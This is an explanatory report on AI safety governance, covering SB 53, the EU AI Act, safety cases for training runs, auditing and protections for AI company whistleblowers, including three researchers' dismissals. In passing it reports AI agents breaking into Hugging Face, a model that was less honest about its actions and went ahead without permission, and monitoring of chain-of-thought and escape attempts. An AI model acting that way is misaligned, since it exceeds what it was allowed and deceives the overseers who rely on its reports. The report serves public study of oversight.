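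SB 53 has more force, but the company writes the rules it has to obey. A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning that much revenue in less than eight minutes. The law also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because a promise to take "appropriate" measures is hard to break. California passed further laws on AI auditors in 2026. An auditor's opinion would be more useful if the auditor could judge whether the framework's limits are sensible, as well as whether the company kept to them.

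The clearest outside power to stop a release is in the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market. Developers can sign the code of practice to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the part on safety and security, but the Act still applies to both. The Commission's recall power does not require developers to get approval before a release, and it would not stop a training run in Texas.

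Even voluntary promises may have some legal effect. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that American courts can use voluntary standards to decide what reasonable care requires. It cites a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owner negligent for not having a working radio, although most tugboats had none. By the same reasoning, a developer that ignored a common safety standard might lose a lawsuit after an accident. But a court can award damages only after the harm, and a large enough disaster could cost more than any company could pay.

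### Safety cases for training runs

On the day of the Accord, OpenAI published a proposal for safety cases covering reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewarded for success. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes its three parts. The developer would show that training does not reward cheating, that the model cannot get out of its test environment, and that monitors would notice if it tried. The developer would also store records of the model's actions that nobody could alter, and an automatic alarm could pause the run.

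A safety case for an AI training run raises a problem that aviation and nuclear safety cases do not. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deploying a system, but before a training run there is no finished system to argue about. The developer has to show that it could contain whatever the run produces, a little like designing a reactor's containment building without knowing the size of the reactor.

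Stelling and colleagues list three arguments usually used in AI safety cases. The model is unable to do serious harm, safeguards would stop it, or it would not try. Inability is the easiest to test, and OpenAI relied on it for years. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release. It cannot use that argument for Astra's cyber risks because it rated Astra Critical for hacking. It now has to show that its safeguards work against a capable model or that the model would not try to get round them, and both are much harder to demonstrate.

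OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The proposal also does not cover a model's internal use or public release, for which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate controls.

A safety case is worth little if managers accept it unfinished, as they did with the one for the Nimrod aircraft. A safety case for a training run would be more convincing if it named the person who could reject it, and if that person's bonus did not depend on the run.

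### An authority with no agreed limit

Even an independent reviewer needs a definite limit to defend. Thiokol's engineers had a minimum launch temperature of 53°F, NASA's technical authorities had the rule that a spacecraft must survive two failures, and the operators of Davis-Besse had a licence that allowed no leaks through the nozzles. In each case people argued about the limit or overlooked it, but they could have cited it.

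AI has few limits that a model can be tested against. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is meant to prevent events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while its framework for regulators starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. Both thresholds describe disasters to avoid rather than a testable property of a model. Every company that Stelling and colleagues studied scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

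Tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR it was "very difficult" to show that results mean much outside the settings of a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that none of the company's existing tests had covered. OpenAI suspended its staff's access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited access.

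One workable substitute for an agreed standard is to compare a model with the one before it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission. Reviewers could argue that it was worse without agreeing on how good a model must be. But if the previous model already misbehaved, and the new one only has to be no worse, people may come to accept the misbehaviour, as NASA accepted eroded O-rings.

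On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed limits for the whole industry. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. To decide when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. The formula is:

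perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of pieces the text is cut into, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity is precise, but developers cannot easily compare their figures. Suppose the logarithms for a passage add up to −200. A company that cuts the passage into 100 pieces gets a perplexity of exp(200/100), or 7.4. A company that cuts it into 130 pieces gets exp(200/130), or 4.7, although its model predicts the passage no better. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that figures from different developers are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements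 from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot check them.

The monitoring requirement seems more promising than the measure because, like the rule about surviving two failures, it states a condition for operating safely. A reviewer could refuse permission if nobody had shown that the monitors work.

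### Whether the comparison with aircraft and reactors holds

AI models also change much faster than aircraft. The FAA took about five years to certify the 737 MAX. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, while Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will take four months. An evaluator could therefore finish a careful report on a model after customers have stopped using it.

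Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think auditors can cope with this. They propose that an audit's conclusions state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Automated checks would track what changes daily, a major release or incident would trigger a new review, and auditors would periodically examine slower-moving matters such as governance and safety culture. The proposal borrows from financial auditing, including an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

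They regard only the lower two of their four levels of assurance as feasible today. At the top level, an auditor could rule out that a company was deceiving the auditor about anything important. That matters because companies under pressure sometimes mislead their reviewers, as BAE and FirstEnergy did.

AI now does some of the engineering, which can make independent checking harder. In September 2026 OpenAI warned that, as AI takes on more research and development, people may struggle to monitor or direct the process, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. OpenAI added that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet. Independent checking works because the designer and the checker are unlikely to make the same mistake. If a company uses one model to write the code, design the tests and summarise the results for the reviewer, a single flaw in that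 model could affect all three. Nuclear rules that require someone other than the designer to verify a design were not written for a designer with thousands of identical copies. Using a different company's model to check the work would help, but rival companies may train on similar data, so their models could share blind spots.

Kroll and colleagues argue that the lessons of older industries apply to AI, even though it is new. In their view, safety depends on how people, machines, incentives and rules interact, so testing the model alone cannot establish it, just as testing an O-ring in a laboratory could not establish that the shuttle was safe. In one of their examples, Boeing argued to regulators that the system behind the 737 MAX crashes had worked well in a military tanker, but the MAX version differed in important ways. AI developers are similarly tempted to rely on a model's good behaviour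 as a chatbot when they put it in charge of other software.

They support the comparison, but not every tool that AI companies have borrowed. They are suspicious of audits and documents that nobody has shown to reduce accidents, and want organisations to have senior safety staff and to reward people who habitually look for faults. They also reject the framing of AI as a potential disaster in itself, and think that talk of catastrophe from future systems distracts from present ones. Many of the people who propose safety cases and audits for frontier AI are motivated by fear of such a catastrophe.

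Other researchers take positions in between. Kierans and colleagues describe one group that would apply existing industrial controls to AI with only minor changes. Another group has tried hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices on machine-learning systems. Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues found that these methods uncovered hazards, but that companies would have to keep monitoring the systems after release. Kierans and colleagues favour different tools for different kinds of harm.

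The comparison with traditional engineering is strongest on who should decide. A developer can give a reviewer a separate budget, or forbid a product manager to waive a safety rule, without understanding how a model works. The comparison is weaker on what the reviewer should measure, because engineers understood steel and rubber far better than anyone understands these models. This makes it more important that doubt should stop a release, since a reviewer who must prove danger with poor measurements will nearly always lose the argument.

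According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It could set common limits for reviewers at all three companies to defend, although it would have been founded by the companies that have to meet those limits.

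## Employees who raise safety concerns at AI developers

Because AI developers mostly judge their own models, outsiders often depend on employees to tell them when something is wrong. Employees who speak up can lose their jobs, and sometimes shares worth far more than their salaries.

### The agreements that kept former staff quiet

From at least 2017, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI threatened to strip those who refused of shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

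OpenAI backed down over its non-disparagement agreements after press coverage in May 2024. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* includes a former employee's account of an email in which the company offered to release them from their promise not to disparage it. The email's legal force was unclear because the original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. The former employee was never very worried about the money, but wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust them with confidential information. Such a promise can therefore keep conscientious people quiet even when nobody threatens them.

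In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, then wrote to the company, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their argument that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because these laws protect people who report illegal acts and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

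The signatories made four requests:

- Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding shares.
- Staff should be able to report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
- Staff should be free to discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not punish someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

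Companies had the most reason to resist the last request, because it lets employees judge when the other routes have failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was crucial and noted that it already had an anonymous hotline.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The signatories could answer that their agreements stopped them from saying more, but outsiders still could not judge whether they were right.

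### What the companies promise their staff

In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* tells staff to use that policy to report breaches of the framework. Also in October 2024, Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to let staff report breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy. It also promised that no agreement with a former employee would prevent them from raising safety concerns in public.

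The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, assessed seven developers in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Employees can read an unpublished policy, but outsiders cannot compare it with other companies' policies or tell whether the company has weakened it.

Even a good policy guarantees only that somebody will listen. According to a New York Times report, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Months later, in July 2026, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which a group of members of Congress cited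 the report.

If the report is accurate, OpenAI's executives cited the schedule as their reason for not acting on a specific safety warning. At the end of October, OpenAI said that its new monitors had raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead when it ran them on records of the attack. This suggests the two employees were right that better monitoring was possible, although OpenAI built the new monitors knowing what the attack had looked like.

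### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which has required developers to follow their own safety frameworks since January 2026, also protects some employees who raise safety concerns. It covers those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk". This means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

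Employees can take a safety concern to a manager, a colleague with the power to investigate, the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to the company's directors.

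An employee outside this group can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected violations of the law. It does not protect people who report a danger that involves no violation, which is the gap that the Right to Warn signatories described.

Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect a wider group across the United States, including former employees and independent contractors. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), they could report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public. The bill has supporters in both parties. Grassley tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November.

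If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting a broader AI bill so that it overrides only state laws weaker than its own rules. That could help SB 53's protections survive federal legislation.

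European Union whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They apply to contractors and former staff as well as employees. A worker can go straight to the authorities, and the European AI Office has an online channel for reports. The rules also protect a worker who goes public after the authorities fail to act in time, or when the public faces imminent danger. If an employer penalises a worker who has spoken up, it must show that it had another reason. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but would find it hard to enforce European employment rights against an American employer.

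### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there and two months before his shares would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

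Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what would happen as the race intensified, because a company under pressure has to "skip steps in the oversight process". His forecast was based on the mood inside two companies, and his evidence was what colleagues had told him.

Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, partly confirmed this in a public reply, putting the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* also quotes his admission that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger thought that Anthropic was trying its best and that current models could not cause extinction. He and Coxon seem to have agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether working at the company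 reduced or increased it.

Coxon reached an audience of millions by leaving, and within days the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing AI development. But he gave up the chance to see what his former employer did next.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They had campaigned to preserve people's ability to read a model's "chain of thought", the working notes that many models write before they answer. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper on using these notes to monitor AI, which Wang co-authored. OpenAI's investigators used such notes to work out how its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

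That summer, staff at several companies discussed new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it at OpenAI and wrote a similar one with colleagues. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

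On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", but the company began looking for a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story.

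The three say they received no written explanation. They have described what OpenAI told them in person:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets from what he shared |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack | He was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation, so talking to METR was his job |
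| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information. They believe the company was punishing them for their views on safety. In an open letter to its board members and safety committees, they warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

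OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement that its investigation found a breach beyond what their letter described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports its claim that they broke the rules more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with outside evaluators. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was.

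OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed agree that the company was investigating a leak, that it examined the researchers' phones, and that some of the researchers had used Signal to talk to an outside researcher. They disagree about whether anyone shared secrets and why the company dismissed the researchers.

Some evidence favours the company. It had a reason unrelated to silencing critics to search for a leak, and it had tolerated blunt criticism before. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and happy to be allowed to say so.

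OpenAI dismissed three of its most outspoken safety researchers on the same day without giving them written reasons. It has faced similar accusations over earlier dismissals. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In January 2026, as Sayidali and colleagues describe, it fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

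In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi argues that this record justifies scepticism, though he accepts that a company may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain a dismissal. Several other disputed dismissals do not show what happened in this one, and without the investigation's findings an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI punished dissent, enforced its rules or did both.

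The chilling effect does not depend on the answer, because staff who do not know what the three did wrong cannot know how to avoid the same fate. The cautious choice is to stop talking to outsiders. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outsiders, though he is not a neutral source. thezvi notes that current staff have not commented publicly, which could reflect fear, agreement or ordinary discretion.

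On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and none of the researchers appears to have sued. The researchers had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but so far it has not, and METR was among the evaluators it signed agreements with in November.

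### Contact with evaluators and the need for secrecy

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling who learns its designs, because rivals could copy them. A company cannot let each employee decide alone which secrets to share, and disappearing messages make it impossible to check afterwards what was shared. The deletions also destroyed records that might have cleared the researchers, although Korbak says disappearing messages are considered a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley.

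Outside evaluators can do little unless employees are willing to explain things to them. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, for which Korbak was the technical contact, revealed that hundreds of agents had taken part. Coxon called reading it "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" and resigned days later. A rule against informal contact might have prevented a leak, but it would have made that report harder to write.

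Anthropic has tried to define what employees may share. It told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considers too likely to leak. This gives employees a rule they can follow, but it excludes architecture, which the three OpenAI researchers were worried about. An evaluator who cannot see a design could still test its effects, for example by checking whether the model's notes reveal what it is going to do. OpenAI has published tests of this kind.

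The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". A useful rule would name the approved organisations, provide a channel that keeps a record of conversations, and name someone who must answer questions about unclear cases quickly and in writing. OpenAI could then distinguish a leak from an authorised discussion, and employees accused of leaking would have evidence to defend themselves.

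The company could also ask its board's safety committee to review any proposed dismissal of someone who works with evaluators. In 2009 the NRC ordered the Tennessee Valley Authority to make a similar check, but the authority did not follow the order properly, so the committee would need to see every case.

### How a nuclear engineer's position differs

| | Engineer at an American nuclear plant | Safety researcher at a frontier AI developer in California |
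|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of reactor owners and their contractors | Employees whose job covers critical safety incidents |
| Which concerns count | Any possible safety violation | A danger of catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53 |
| Who may hear them | The employer, the NRC or Congress | Certain managers and colleagues, the state's Attorney General or a federal authority |
| Who can check whether the concern is right | NRC inspectors with access to the plant | Evaluators the company has invited |
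| Who must prove the reason for a dismissal | The employer, once the worker shows that the concern contributed | The same |
| Where to seek a remedy | The Department of Labor, then a federal court | A state court |
| What happens if staff in general are afraid | The NRC can publish a warning letter or order changes | No regulator has this task |

The rules on proof are almost identical, and if Balesni, Korbak or Wang sued under SB 53, OpenAI might have to reveal its reasons in court. But they would first have to show that the law protected what they did. They probably count as covered employees because they worked on safety. Their warnings to managers about unreadable models might be protected if a court accepted that a design still under discussion posed a "specific and substantial danger". Their conversations with Greenblatt and METR probably would not be, since neither is a government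 authority.

SB 53 would probably not have covered Coxon, whose job was to train models. Nor would it have covered the executive's child-safety concerns, unless they involved a possible catastrophe on the scale the law describes. The threshold for a nuclear engineer is much lower, because a possible violation of a plant's licence is enough, whereas AI developers have no licence.

Reporting to the NRC also avoids most of the conflict over secrecy. The NRC has technical staff and legal procedures for protecting trade secrets, so an engineer can show the agency a confidential document without making it public. An AI researcher can report to California's Attorney General, but that office has far less expertise in judging whether a new model design is dangerous.

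The largest difference between nuclear plants and AI developers is what happens to the employer when workers are afraid to raise concerns. The NRC did not let the Millstone plant restart until it was satisfied that workers felt able to raise them. Casar's group similarly wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place, but as members of the minority party they could only ask. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena the answers that OpenAI has not given.
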